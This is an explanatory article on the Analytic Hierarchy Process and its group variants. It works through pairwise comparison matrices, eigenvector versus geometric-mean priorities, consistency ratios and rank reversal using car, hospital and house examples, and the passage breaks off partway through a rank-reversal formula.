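# The Analytic Hierarchy Process and DS/AHP for groups whose members carry different weight

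## What the Analytic Hierarchy Process does, and what a group adds to the problem

The Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP) is a method for ranking options on more than one criterion. The mathematician Thomas Saaty developed it in the 1970s, and governments, firms and hospitals have used it since. In its usual form, people compare criteria or options two at a time and state how many times one outweighs the other, rather than scoring each option directly. A calculation then turns their answers into one number for each option.

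*Multi-criteria decision making based on DSmT-AHP* (Dezert, Tacnet and colleagues, 2010) describes a buyer choosing among four cars, A, B, C and D, on fuel economy, reliability and style. If one car were best on all three, the choice would be easy, but more often each car is better in some respects and worse in others. Fuel economy has a unit of measurement, reliability might have one, such as breakdowns per year, and style has none. Even with a unit for each, the buyer would still have to decide how much extra fuel a year without breakdowns is worth. The buyer therefore needs both a measure of each car on each criterion and a way to trade one criterion off against another. AHP obtains both from the buyer's answers to the same kind of question.

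The cars are called *alternatives*, the three ways they differ are *criteria*, and the buyer is the *decision maker*.

### From a hierarchy to a ranking

The decision maker begins by drawing the problem as a hierarchy. The goal, buying the best car, is at the top. The three criteria are below it, and the four cars are at the bottom, each with a line to every criterion. The most popular AHP models have just these three layers, according to *Multiple-criteria Heuristic Rating Estimation* (2022), though a user can split a criterion into subcriteria and split those further. Saaty and Peniwati, in *How to Make a Decision*, say a layer belongs where it is if one can compare its items using an item in the layer above as the yardstick. They advise working down from the goal and up from the alternatives until the two halves meet.

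Their main case is a county hospital in western Pennsylvania that wanted a plan for the care of terminally ill patients. Its planners considered three models: full care in the hospital; care by the family at home, with the hospital available for emergencies; and care shared between hospital and home, with visiting nurses. The planners found "benefits" and "costs" too general to judge, so they drew a separate hierarchy for each and broke them down into 17 specific benefits, among them palliative care and relief of distress after a death, and nine specific costs. Full hospital care and shared care scored almost the same on benefits, at 0.43 and 0.45, but full hospital care took 0.58 of the total cost weight and shared care only 0.22. The hospital chose shared care. The benefits alone would have given the planners very little basis for choosing between these two models, which supports Saaty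 and Peniwati's remark that how a problem is modelled significantly affects the outcome.

Once the hierarchy is in place, the decision maker compares each pair of items in a layer, judging which is more important, or better, with respect to the item above, and by how many times. In the car example, the buyer first compares the criteria, and judges reliability to be three times as important as fuel economy, fuel economy four times as important as style, and reliability five times as important as style. These answers are not fully consistent, and real answers usually are not. The buyer then compares each pair of cars on fuel economy, reliability and style separately.

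Each round of answers fills a table, the *pairwise comparison matrix*, and each table yields a set of *priorities*, numbers that sum to one and express the relative weight of the items. Saaty obtains them from the table's principal eigenvector. The last step is to multiply a car's priority on each criterion by the priority of that criterion and add up the products. Saaty (1977), in *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures*, gives two uses for the resulting totals. Someone who needs a single option takes the one with the highest total, and someone with money or staff to distribute can divide them among the options in proportion to their totals. The second use is much more demanding, because a ministry that divides a budget this way needs the ratios between the totals to be meaningful, while a car buyer only needs the right car to rank first.

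In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, people compare items in pairs instead of giving each one a score out of ten. Saaty's opening chapter on the method, *Hierarchies and Priorities*, illustrates this with the analogy of estimating the weights of some light objects without a scale. One can lift each object and guess its weight in pounds, or lift two, go back and forth between them, and judge only how much heavier one feels than the other. The second procedure takes more steps, but each step is easier. Comparing every object with every other also gives more information than the task requires, which makes it possible to detect careless or confused answers. The work grows quickly with the number of alternatives.

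The same chapter states two assumptions. All the alternatives are known at the start, and each judgement is a definite number, with no probability or doubt attached. Critics have questioned the first because adding an alternative can change the order of the old ones (rank reversal). The second is a problem when a decision maker wants to answer "I don't know".

### Origins

Before entering academic life, Saaty worked at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. *The Magic of the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP)* (Cooper, 2017) recounts that he and distinguished colleagues there failed to find a workable way to handle negotiations and political trade-offs. He wanted a method that followed the way ordinary people weigh things up. He joined the Wharton School in 1969. He traced the theory to a contingency-planning problem in 1972 and then to a large study of Sudan's possible futures, which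 produced a list of priorities and an investment plan.

The 1977 paper, published in a journal of mathematical psychology, was the first to set out the whole theory. Wedley (2017), in *Saaty 1977*, notes that the paper never uses the name "Analytic Hierarchy Process", which came a few years later. Wedley adds that ratio measurement, comparison matrices, eigenvectors and hierarchies were all well established by then, so Saaty's originality lay in how he used and combined them. *Dr. Thomas L. Saaty*, a page from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, dates Saaty's textbook to 1980 and Expert Choice, a program for personal computers, to 1983. The program mattered more than it may seem to now, because when Wedley tried the procedure on volunteers in Melbourne in 1981, he had to connect them to a university mainframe by telephone.

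### The task in order

For a group of people, the whole job runs as follows.

1. **Structure** the problem as a hierarchy of goal, criteria and alternatives.
2. **Compare** the items in each layer two at a time.
3. **Derive priorities** from each table of comparisons.
4. **Check** whether the answers in each table are consistent enough to use, and put the questions again if they are not.
5. **Synthesise** the priorities into a weighted total for each alternative.
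6. **Weight the people**, by deciding how much say each decision maker gets.
7. **Combine** their judgements into one result.
8. **Test** how far the result depends on particular judgements and weights.

A single buyer can skip steps 6 and 7. The order of the steps can also vary. A group may merge its members' answers pair by pair before anyone derives a priority, or it may let every member finish a ranking and then merge the rankings. These two methods may give different results. In either case, the members must be weighted before their answers or rankings are combined.

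### What changes when several people decide

Saaty and Peniwati hold that one person's knowledge is rarely adequate for a decision about the welfare of a group. An exercise they report gives some evidence that several people together can do the comparisons well. An audience of about 30 compared seven drinks by how much of each Americans consume, and reached consensus on every pair. The resulting priorities were 0.327 for water and 0.177 for coffee, compared with 0.330 and 0.180 in the official statistics. Wine came out at almost double its true share, 0.019 against 0.010, but it was the smallest item, and the priorities were broadly right.

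The exercise was a favourable case, though, because the audience managed to agree and could look up the correct answer afterwards. The hospital planners also worked by consensus, but they had no statistic to check their result against. Many groups have no such statistic and do not reach consensus either.

Suppose three people are choosing a car for their office to share: the manager who signs for it, the mechanic who will look after it and a colleague who will do most of the driving. They may want different things from the car. If the manager puts fuel economy first and the driver puts reliability first, answering more carefully will not remove the difference. *Hierarchies and Priorities* lists several ways to proceed. The members can discuss the question until they converge, or they can bargain, each giving way on pairs that matter little to them in return for concessions on pairs that matter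 a lot. Failing that, each can carry out a separate evaluation, and an outside party can work out a joint result. Only this last option needs a formula for combining the members' evaluations, but it is the one left when discussion and bargaining fail or the members never meet.

A formula has to set how much say each person gets, and equal shares are also a choice. The office might want the mechanic's view of reliability to count for more because the mechanic is more likely to be right about it, or the manager's view to count for more because the manager carries the responsibility. Dezert and colleagues insist on keeping these reasons separate. For them, *reliability*, when applied to people, is a source's ability to give the correct answer, and one should estimate it from a track record where there is one. *Importance* is the weight that the procedure's designer chooses to give a source,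 and it can rest on rank or politics. This distinction is easier to accept in the abstract than to apply to an actual committee, where the senior person is often also the most experienced, and where a low weight can look like a judgment of someone's competence even if nobody meant it that way.

Group members may also not know enough to make every judgement. Saaty and Peniwati note that a full comparison of *n* items takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 judgements. Four cars therefore require six judgements on each of the three criteria, and the criteria themselves require another three, so each member must make 21 judgements, or 63 for the group of three. The driver may have driven only A and C, and the manager may have no useful opinion on reliability. One remedy is to have people judge only in their own areas, which Saaty recommends where the expertise divides neatly. Another is to ask for fewer comparisons,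 since *n* − 1 well-chosen ones are enough to determine a set of priorities. But the priorities still sum to one over all the cars, and a reader of the final figures cannot tell a firm opinion from a guess made to complete the form. This is a serious problem in a group, because the guess counts as much in the joint result as another member's knowledge.

Two later methods address these difficulties. *The Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence* (Beynon, Curry and Morgan, 2000) provided the basis for DS/AHP, in which decision makers judge only the alternatives, singly or in subsets, on which they have a view, and the remaining belief is recorded as ignorance. *A method of aggregation in DS/AHP for group decision-making* (Beynon, 2005) extended DS/AHP to groups whose members differ in importance, with a choice of university textbooks as the test case. Dezert and colleagues designed DSmT-AHP in 2010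 to handle sharp conflict between judgements and to treat importance and reliability separately, whereas Beynon's group method had treated them as one.

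## Comparing in pairs, deriving priorities and checking consistency

### The scale and the matrix

Saaty's scale runs from 1, for two items that matter equally, to 9, for an extreme difference between them. A decision maker can give a number directly or choose a verbal label, which a fixed table converts into a number. Bana e Costa and Vansnick, in *A critical analysis of the eigenvalue method used to derive priorities*, give the usual labels:

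| Dominance of one item over the other | Number |
|---|---|
| equal | 1 |
| moderate | 3 |
| strong | 5 |
| very strong | 7 |
| extreme | 9 |

The even numbers stand for judgements that fall between two labels. In words, then, the car buyer finds reliability moderately more important than fuel economy and strongly more important than style, and puts fuel economy over style somewhere between moderate and strong. The pairwise comparison matrix for the three criteria is:

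| | Fuel economy | Reliability | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fuel economy** | 1 | 1/3 | 4 |
| **Reliability** | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| **Style** | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1 |

Each entry is the ratio of the row item's weight to the column item's weight. Diagonal entries are 1, and each entry below the diagonal is the reciprocal of the one opposite, so the buyer supplies only the three judgements above the diagonal. *On the Measurement of Intangibles* (Saaty, 2013) describes a family choosing among three houses on eight criteria. The family needs 28 judgements for the criteria and 24 for the houses, three on each criterion. Saaty advises against putting more than about seven items in one matrix.

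### Why an eigenvector

Suppose the buyer had exact priorities in mind, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, and every answer was the exact ratio of two of them, so that *a*ᵢⱼ = *w*ᵢ/*w*ⱼ. The answers would then agree with one another: *a*ᵢⱼ × *a*ⱼₖ would equal *a*ᵢₖ for any three items. A matrix with this property is *consistent*. Now multiply each entry in row *i* by the priority of the item in its column, and add up:

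(*w*ᵢ/*w*₁)*w*₁ + (*w*ᵢ/*w*₂)*w*₂ + … + (*w*ᵢ/*w*ₙ)*w*ₙ = *nw*ᵢ

Each of the *n* terms equals *w*ᵢ, so the terms in each row sum to *n* times that row's priority. For all rows together, *Aw* = *nw*. The vector *w* is therefore an eigenvector of *A*, a list of numbers that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, and that constant, *n*, is its eigenvalue. All the other eigenvalues of a consistent matrix are zero.

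The buyer's answers do not agree in this way. If reliability is three times as important as fuel economy, and fuel economy four times as important as style, reliability should be twelve times as important as style, but the buyer said five. No set of priorities reproduces all three answers. Saaty proposed keeping the equation but replacing the constant with *λ*, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, so that *Aw* = *λw*. By Perron's theorem, a matrix of positive numbers has exactly one such *w* with positive entries summing to one, so the procedure always gives a single answer.

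If item *i* is judged *a*ᵢⱼ times as important as item *j*, then *a*ᵢⱼ*w*ⱼ estimates the priority of *i*. Each row of the matrix gives *n* such estimates, one from each column. In the eigenvector, each priority is proportional to the average of its estimates.

For the car criteria, Dezert and colleagues obtain *λ* = 3.0857 and priorities of 0.2797 for fuel economy, 0.6267 for reliability and 0.0936 for style. As a check, multiplying the first row of the matrix by these priorities gives 0.2797 + 0.6267/3 + 4 × 0.0936 = 0.863, which equals 3.0857 × 0.2797. The priorities imply that reliability outweighs fuel economy by a factor of 2.24, fuel economy outweighs style by 2.99 and reliability outweighs style by 6.70. The buyer had answered 3, 4 and 5, but the first two answers imply 3 × 4 = 12 for the third. The priorities spread this discrepancy equally over the three answers, lowering the first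 two and raising the third by a factor of about 1.34, the cube root of 12/5.

### Row geometric means

A second method, which needs only a pocket calculator, is to multiply the entries in each row, take the *n*th root of each product, and divide each root by the sum of the roots. The row products for the car criteria are 4/3, 15 and 1/20, with cube roots 1.101, 2.466 and 0.368. Dividing these roots by their total of 3.935 gives 0.2797, 0.6267 and 0.0936, the same priorities as before.

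With three items, the two methods always agree. If every entry of the matrix is divided by the ratio that the row-mean priorities imply, each row contains 1, some number *x* and its reciprocal, in some order. All the rows therefore have the same sum, which is the condition *Aw* = *λw*. In the car matrix, *x* is 1.34 and the sum is 1 + 1.34 + 0.75, or about 3.09, the same *λ* as before. With four or more items, a row contains several discrepancies of different sizes, and the two methods can disagree.

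The row means have a statistical justification. Taking logarithms turns ratios into differences, so one can look for the priorities that bring ln *w*ᵢ − ln *w*ⱼ as close as possible to ln *a*ᵢⱼ across the whole matrix. Andrecut (2014), in *Decision Making via AHP*, shows that the sum of the squared errors has a single minimum, where each ln *w*ᵢ is the average of the logarithms in row *i*, which is the logarithm of the row's geometric mean. Krivulin (2026), in *Application of log-Chebyshev approximation and tropical algebra to multicriteria problems*, accordingly classes the geometric mean as an optimal fit and the eigenvector as a heuristic that usually gives acceptable results without optimising anything. The geometric mean is optimal for squared logarithmic error, but one can choose another measure. Krivulin's own method minimises the largest logarithmic error and sometimes has more than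 one solution.

How much the choice can matter appears from a matrix of five alternatives that Bozóki and Csató (2026), in *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method*, take from earlier work. The decision maker judges the first two alternatives equal. The first beats the other three by 3, 9 and 9, and the second beats them by 5, 8 and 5. The row products are 243 and 200, so the geometric mean puts the first alternative on top, and the eigenvector puts the second there:

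| Alternative | Eigenvector | Row geometric mean | Eigenvector, question reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.6 | 38.7 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 39.0 | 37.3 | 36.4 |
| 3 | 16.7 | 16.1 | 15.1 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

(Priorities in per cent. The last column belongs to the dispute over the eigenvector, below.)

### Measuring inconsistency

Saaty chose *λ* partly because it also measures how inconsistent the judgements are. As above, *ε*ᵢⱼ is each judgement divided by the ratio the priorities imply. Every row of the table of *ε*ᵢⱼ sums to *λ*, so the whole table sums to *nλ*. The table has *n* ones on the diagonal, and the other entries form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, *ε* and 1/*ε*. Each pair sums to at least 2, and to exactly 2 only when *ε* is 1. The total is therefore at least *n* + *n*(*n* − 1) = *n*², so *λ* is at least *n*, with equality only when every judgement matches its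 ratio exactly.

The *consistency index* is the excess of *λ* over *n*, divided by *n* − 1:

CI = (*λ* − *n*)/(*n* − 1)

For the car criteria this is 0.0857/2, or 0.043. By itself the figure means little, so Saaty compares it with what blind answering would produce. One fills the upper half of a matrix at random from the seventeen values 1/9, 1/8, …, 1/2, 1, 2, …, 9, adds the reciprocals below and computes the index. The average over many such matrices, 50,000 of them in one of Saaty's runs, is the *random index*, RI. Obata and Shiraishi (2026), in *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices*, reproduce the standard values:

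| Number of items | Random index |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 1.24 |
| 7 | 1.32 |
| 8 | 1.41 |
| 9 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 1.49 |

The *consistency ratio*, CR, is CI divided by RI. For the car criteria it is 0.043/0.58, or about 0.07, so the buyer's answers are roughly 7 per cent as inconsistent as random ones.

Saaty accepts a matrix if its consistency ratio is 0.1 or less. According to Obata and Shiraishi, Saaty first applied this limit to the consistency index, with no theoretical basis, and then applied it to the ratio when it became doubtful whether one limit on the index could suit matrices of every size. Saaty later defended 0.1 by an argument from orders of magnitude. On a scale of 1 to 10, changing a judgement by a whole unit makes it a different judgement, and changing it by a hundredth makes a negligible difference, so corrections should be in tenths. A much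 stricter limit would also leave no room for the inconsistency that comes with learning something new. The argument makes it plausible that the limit should be nearer 0.1 than 0.01 or 1, but it hardly justifies a more exact value.

Saaty recommends stricter limits for small matrices, 0.05 for three items and 0.09 for four. The car matrix, with a ratio of 0.07, passes the familiar rule but fails the limit for three items. Koczkodaj's index measures how far the direct answer is from the indirect one in the matrix's worst triple of judgements, which for the car buyer gives 1 − 5/12, or 0.58. *Recent advances on inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* (2015) reports Koczkodaj's limit as 1/3, so the matrix fails this test too. Whether software marks the buyer's ratio as acceptable therefore depends on the convention it uses.

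It is still an open question whether a consistency ratio of 0.1 means the same for four items as for nine. Obata and Shiraishi propose that any consistency index should have a value for a matrix equal to the average of its values for the smaller matrices formed by deleting one item at a time. An index that averages the discrepancy over all triples of items meets this condition. They consider the meaning of Saaty's uniform limit unclear until someone defines equal consistency for matrices of different sizes.

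A matrix with unanswered comparisons needs its own random index. The eigenvalue method for incomplete matrices fills the gaps with the values that make *λ* smallest, so a matrix with gaps looks more consistent than a full one. *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (2026) points out that with the ordinary random index, too many incomplete matrices pass the consistency check, and more pass as the number of gaps grows. If a person answers only the *n* − 1 comparisons needed to link all the items, no answer can contradict another, so the consistency index is always zero.

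### When a matrix fails

Saaty suggests first finding the most inconsistent judgement, then working out the range of values that would reduce the inconsistency, and then asking the decision maker to consider a plausible value in that range. If the decision maker declines, the same is done with the next most inconsistent judgement. If the decision maker changes none of the judgements, the decision is postponed until people understand the criteria better.

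In the house example, the family first judged the neighbourhood six times as important as the general condition of the house. With that judgement, *λ* for the eight criteria was 9.669, the consistency index was 0.238 and the consistency ratio was 0.17. When each judgement was divided by the ratio of the two criteria's priorities, this one stood out as 5.3 times too large. Saaty then derived the priorities again without it, and the other 27 judgements implied that the general condition was 2.18 times as important as the neighbourhood. The family was to revise its judgement towards this value, and in Saaty's illustration the 6 becomes 1/2.

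That is a large change, and it reverses the original judgement. It may be right, since people do enter comparisons backwards by mistake. But the suggested value comes entirely from the other answers, so a family that accepts it without rethinking neighbourhoods only makes its matrix more consistent. The diagnosis is also less certain than it looks. Another method in the same article identifies the judgement whose slight change would lower *λ* fastest, and this is a different pair, the age of the house and its financing.

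With three items, the diagnosis cannot show which judgement to revise, because each is off by the same factor. The car buyer could remove the inconsistency by raising reliability over style to 12, lowering reliability over fuel economy to 1.25, or lowering fuel economy over style to 1.67. Only the buyer can know which answer was careless. The judgements don't have to be fully consistent, however. Raising reliability over style from 5 to 6 reduces the consistency ratio to 0.046, which is within Saaty's stricter limit.

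### Why consistency does not show accuracy

A matrix for two items is always consistent. The decision maker gives one number and its reciprocal goes in the opposite cell, so *λ* is exactly 2 and the index is zero. The ratio measures only how much answers conflict with one another, so a mechanic who confuses two of the four cars, and answers every question about them accordingly, can also produce a perfectly consistent matrix.

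Evidence of accuracy has to come from outside the matrix. Besides the drinks exercise, Saaty reports a trial with four identical chairs placed 9, 15, 21 and 28 yards from a light. Saaty's children, aged five and seven, compared the chairs' brightness in pairs, and Saaty's wife did so separately. By the inverse square law, the chairs should receive about 61, 22, 11 and 6 per cent of the light, and Saaty found both sets of priorities close to these figures. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and tested a visible quantity, and there is no comparable law for checking judgements of style.

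The consistency ratio also doesn't show how secure a ranking is. In *Geometric mean-based pairwise comparison method with the reference values*, Kułakowski, Pustelnik and Szybowski (2026) study a version of the method where some items have known values. They treat each judgement as a measurement with random error and estimate the priorities by regression on the logarithms. This gives standard errors, from which they calculate the probability that two items are in the right order. If the probability is too low, they report a tie. This probability is more useful than the consistency ratio to someone who has to choose, because highly inconsistent answers can still rank items reliably if the items are far apart, and quite consistent answers may fail to separate two that are close.

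### The dispute over the eigenvector

The buyer could instead have said how many times *less* important style is than reliability. This gives the same information, but exchanges the rows and columns of the matrix. The entries of the eigenvector must then be inverted so that the most important item comes first. For three items, or for a consistent matrix, this gives the original priorities. Otherwise the priorities may differ. In the last column of the five-alternative table above, reversing the question moves the first alternative ahead of the second, although the matrix has a consistency ratio of 0.082 and so passes Saaty's test.

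With an arithmetic average, the order of the options can depend on the direction in which they are compared. The judgements 4 and 1/4 cancel out, but their average is 2.125, and it is still 2.125 if both are inverted first. Inverting the judgements also inverts their geometric mean, so the geometric mean gives the same order in both directions.

It is harder to say how often this matters. Bozóki and Csató describe a matrix with a consistency ratio of 0.0007 in which two alternatives change places, but their priorities are 15.042 and 15.037 per cent, too close to justify choosing between them. In an early simulation with 2,500 matrices, only close priorities were affected. But Bozóki and Csató also show a matrix with a ratio under 0.1 in which one alternative leads another by 38.1 to 33.2 per cent in one direction and trails it by 33.4 to 37.8 per cent in the other. In a later simulation with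 18 million matrices, the row geometric mean was a good compromise between the two eigenvector results.

Their survey also covers other weaknesses. One, a conflict between two ways of merging a group's judgements, matters only when several people decide. Two others directly concern a single decision maker.

Priorities derived from the eigenvector can sometimes be changed to fit some of the decision maker's judgments better without fitting any others worse. In one matrix of four alternatives, with a consistency ratio of 0.074, the decision maker gives the first alternative 2, 4 and 7 times the weight of the others. The eigenvector's ratios are 1.96, 3.63 and 6.52, all too low. Raising the first priority a little brings all three closer to these judgments and leaves the ratios among the other alternatives unchanged. Row geometric means never have this kind of flaw, but about one eigenvector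 in ten did in a simulation with random matrices of four to six items.

Changing a judgement in an alternative's favour can also lower its priority or rank. A check of all 24 million four-item matrices on Saaty's scale found no case of this, and a simulation with larger matrices found no loss of rank at consistency ratios below 0.2. This is therefore unlikely to happen to anyone who applies the consistency test.

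Saaty argues that the eigenvector is the only correct answer when the matrix is inconsistent. One item can dominate another directly or through a chain, as when reliability outweighs fuel economy, which outweighs style. The row sums of *A* measure dominance in one step, the row sums of *A*² measure it through chains of two steps, and so on. Chains of every length give the same priorities if the matrix is consistent, but not if it is inconsistent. Saaty therefore averages over chains of all lengths, and this average converges to the principal eigenvector. He also argues that weighting the columns of the matrix by the priorities and adding up each row should give a result proportional to the original priorities, a condition only the eigenvector meets.

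Both arguments are mathematically sound, and together they explain the eigenvector better than the word "heuristic" does, but they do not show that it is necessary. Adding up the chains is a choice, and the same reasoning applied to the reversed question leads just as validly to the other eigenvector, with its different ranking. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) finds no universal agreement on the best method, though many studies favour the geometric mean. The geometric mean has the better case on the disputed properties, but Bozóki and Csató themselves add that it remains largely unknown how often the eigenvector's faults affect real decisions. Computing both the eigenvector and the geometric mean takes seconds. If they agree on the leading item, the choice of method makes no difference to the decision. If they disagree, the judgements about the top two items deserve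 another look before anyone defends a winner.

### The order-preservation objection

Saaty (2003), in *Decision-making with the AHP*, gives priorities two meanings: they rank the items, and their ratios express how strongly the decision maker prefers one item to another. Bana e Costa and Vansnick take the second meaning literally. If a person says that *x*₁ dominates *x*₂ more than *x*₃ dominates *x*₄, then the priority ratio *w*₁/*w*₂ should be larger than *w*₃/*w*₄, whenever some set of priorities can achieve this. They call this the condition of order preservation, and it also requires that an item judged better than another receive the higher priority.

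One of their examples has five alternatives. The decision maker judges that the first dominates the fourth strongly (5) and that the fourth dominates the fifth very strongly (7). The eigenvector gives these three alternatives priorities of 0.426, 0.101 and 0.027. The first priority is therefore 4.2 times the fourth, while the fourth is only 3.7 times the fifth, which reverses the relative strength of the two judgements. The consistency ratio is 0.05, low enough that the decision maker isn't prompted to review the judgements. Yet other priorities would preserve the order of strength of all ten judgements. In one such set, the two ratios are 3.1 and 6.3.

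A further example applies the objection to the consistency ratio. Among five alternatives, the first dominates the third (5) more than the second dominates the fourth (3), and the third dominates the fourth (3) more than the first dominates the second (2). To preserve this order, the priorities must satisfy *w*₁/*w*₃ > *w*₂/*w*₄ and *w*₃/*w*₄ > *w*₁/*w*₂. No priorities can satisfy both, because multiplying the inequalities gives *w*₁/*w*₄ > *w*₁/*w*₄. The consistency ratio of these judgements is 0.03, lower than in the example where a solution exists.

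Using row geometric means instead of the eigenvector does not help. They fail the first example too, with ratios of 4.3 and 3.8, and Bana e Costa and Vansnick criticise any method that does not build in the condition. In *Satisfaction of the Condition of Order Preservation*, Mazurek and Kułakowski (2019) measured how often the condition fails. They started from consistent matrices of three to nine items, multiplied or divided each entry by a random factor of up to 4, and derived priorities by both methods. Where the consistency index was below 0.10, the priorities matched the order of the direct judgements for about 90 per cent of pairs and about 96 per cent of comparisons between one pair and another. Above 0.10, the share of correctly ordered pairs fell to between 81 and 87 per cent, depending on the number of items. The two methods never differed by more than about half a percentage point.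 *When is the condition of order preservation met?* (2018) proves that a fully consistent matrix always meets the condition. The car matrix also meets it, despite being inconsistent.

How serious the objection is depends on whether the answers are seen as measurements or preferences. If each answer is a rough measurement, a good estimate will contradict some of them and may have good reason to depart from their order. In an example that Bana e Costa and Vansnick take from Saaty's own work, someone compared the national products of seven countries in pairs, and the resulting priorities came remarkably close to the true shares despite violating the condition five times. If the answers are a person's preferences, there are no true shares to estimate, and the order of the answers may be the most reliable information the person has given. The objection is then serious, especially when the person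 answered in words, because "very strong" certainly means more than "strong", but the two may not correspond to 7 and 5.

### The dispute over the scale

The scale stops at 9, and this alone can make consistency impossible. The car buyer's first two answers, for example, imply a 12. Obata and Shiraishi note that of the 24,137,569 possible matrices for four items with entries on the scale, only 343 are consistent. Saaty replies that items so far apart do not belong in one matrix. He recommends sorting them into clusters of comparable items, with neighbouring clusters sharing one item as a pivot, whose priority in each cluster links the two sets of numbers. This works for long lists of alternatives that differ widely in size, but it is excessive for three criteria when one happens to be minor.

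Converting words into numbers is more difficult. In Bana e Costa and Vansnick's first example, Saaty's values of 3 for "moderate" and 9 for "extreme" led to a reversal in the order of the person's judgements. The priorities they offer instead keep that order, with a ratio of about 2 for "moderate" and ratios of about 14 and 19 for the two "extreme" judgements. The labels also vary between authors. Obata and Shiraishi, for example, attach "moderately" to 7.

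With the eigenvector, such differences can change the ranking. Bozóki and Csató discuss a set of seven alternatives in which every comparison is simply a win or a loss, and the analyst has to pick a number for a win. The first alternative leads if that number is 2, but the second leads if it is 4, and two other pairs also change places. In an application to Formula One prize money for 2014, McLaren received more or less than Williams depending on the power to which all the comparisons were raised. The row geometric mean keeps the same order in both cases, because raising every entry to a power raises every row's mean to the same power. The ratios between the means do change, so a different scale can still alter the totals when several criteria are added together.

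Saaty defends the numbers in the scale by appealing to the Weber-Fechner law of psychophysics. Under this law, a stimulus has to grow by a constant proportion before a person notices a difference, and each noticeable step adds an equal amount to the response, so the responses are in the ratios 1, 2, 3 and so on. The scale stops at 9 because people can sort things into high, medium and low and then divide each of these in the same way, which makes nine grades.

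The first argument supports using whole numbers but sets no upper limit. The second is a reason to have nine grades, but it doesn't establish that the top grade is worth nine times the bottom one. The psychophysical argument is also hard to reconcile with the chair experiment. If judgements follow the logarithm of a stimulus, comparisons of brightness should not have reproduced the physical ratios of light, yet Saaty reports that they nearly did. Such experiments, in which the scale gives roughly the right answer for something measurable, support it better than the derivation does.

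## Turning priorities into a ranking, and the dispute over rank reversal

A synthesis rule combines the priorities of the criteria with the priorities of the alternatives on each criterion to give each alternative one total. Saaty's original rule multiplies an alternative's priority on each criterion by that criterion's priority, then adds the results. Two other rules are in common use, and the three can rank the same alternatives differently. They also behave differently when an alternative is added or removed, and AHP's critics and defenders have argued about this since 1983.

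### Three rules for the same priorities

Dezert and colleagues give the four cars these priorities, with the weight of each criterion in the heading:

| Car | Fuel economy (0.2797) | Reliability (0.6267) | Style (0.0936) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2500 | 0.4733 | 0.1129 |
| B | 0.1304 | 0.0611 | 0.4435 |
| C | 0.5109 | 0.1832 | 0.0565 |
| D | 0.1087 | 0.2824 | 0.3871 |

The *distributive* rule uses the table unchanged, with each column summing to one. Car A's total is 0.2797 × 0.2500 + 0.6267 × 0.4733 + 0.0936 × 0.1129 = 0.377. Car C gets 0.263, D 0.244 and B 0.116, and the four totals also sum to one.

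The *ideal* rule first divides each column by its largest entry, so the best car on a criterion scores 1 and every other car scores a fraction. Saaty (2003), in *Rank, Normalization and Idealization in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, calls this step idealisation and uses normalisation only for division by the sum. The weighted totals are 0.787 for A, 0.534 for C, 0.515 for D and 0.246 for B. The order is the same, though C is now only slightly ahead of D.

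The *multiplicative* rule raises each priority to the power of its criterion's weight and multiplies the results, so that a car's total is a weighted geometric mean:

total = (fuel economy)^0.2797 × (reliability)^0.6267 × (style)^0.0936

This gives 0.346 for A, 0.223 for D, 0.219 for C and 0.091 for B. D moves just ahead of C because of style, on which C is the worst car and D is nearly seven times as good. This advantage adds only 0.031 to D's total in the distributive sum, because style has little weight, but in the product it raises D's total relative to C's by a factor of 1.2.

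Car A wins under all three rules. Suppose, however, that somebody else buys it first. The buyer strikes it off and rescales each column so that the remaining priorities sum to one again. The distributive totals are now 0.417 for D, 0.414 for C and 0.168 for B. D now ranks above C, which was the buyer's second choice, although no judgement about C, D or the criteria has changed. This is a rank reversal. The ideal rule also reverses the two cars, and by a wider margin (0.768 to 0.698), because A was the most reliable car and removing it makes D the new standard for reliability. The multiplicative rule already ranked D above C, so their order stays the same.

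### A copy that changes the winner

Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, gave the example that started the dispute. It has three alternatives, A, B and C (no longer the cars), and three equally important criteria. The priorities of A, B and C are in the ratios 1:9:1 on the first criterion, 9:1:1 on the second and 8:9:1 on the third. Ishizaka and Siraj (2020), in *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks*, work through these numbers as direct scores, where the original used pairwise comparisons. With the distributive rule, B leads:

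| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/11 | 9/11 | 8/18 | 0.45 |
| B | 9/11 | 1/11 | 9/18 | 0.47 |
| C | 1/11 | 1/11 | 1/18 | 0.08 |

Now add D, an exact copy of B:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/20 | 9/12 | 8/27 | 0.37 |
| B | 9/20 | 1/12 | 9/27 | 0.29 |
| C | 1/20 | 1/12 | 1/27 | 0.06 |
| D | 9/20 | 1/12 | 9/27 | 0.29 |

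A has overtaken B. The numerators are unchanged, so the reversal must come from the denominators. On the first criterion, where B is strong, the copy raises the column sum from 11 to 20, which cuts B's lead over A from 8/11 to 8/20. On the second, where A is strong, the sum rises only from 11 to 12, so A's lead falls only from 8/11 to 8/12. The criteria's assigned weights are still equal, but a given difference on the first criterion now counts for a little over half of what it did, and on the second for more than nine tenths.

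Schoner (1991), in *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP*, puts this in general form. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be the value of alternative *i* on criterion *j* before any rescaling, *w*ⱼ the weight of the criterion, and *k*ⱼ the factor that makes the column sum to one. Then:

total of *i* = *w*₁*k*₁*x*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*k*₂*x*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*ₘ*k*ₘ*x*ᵢₘ

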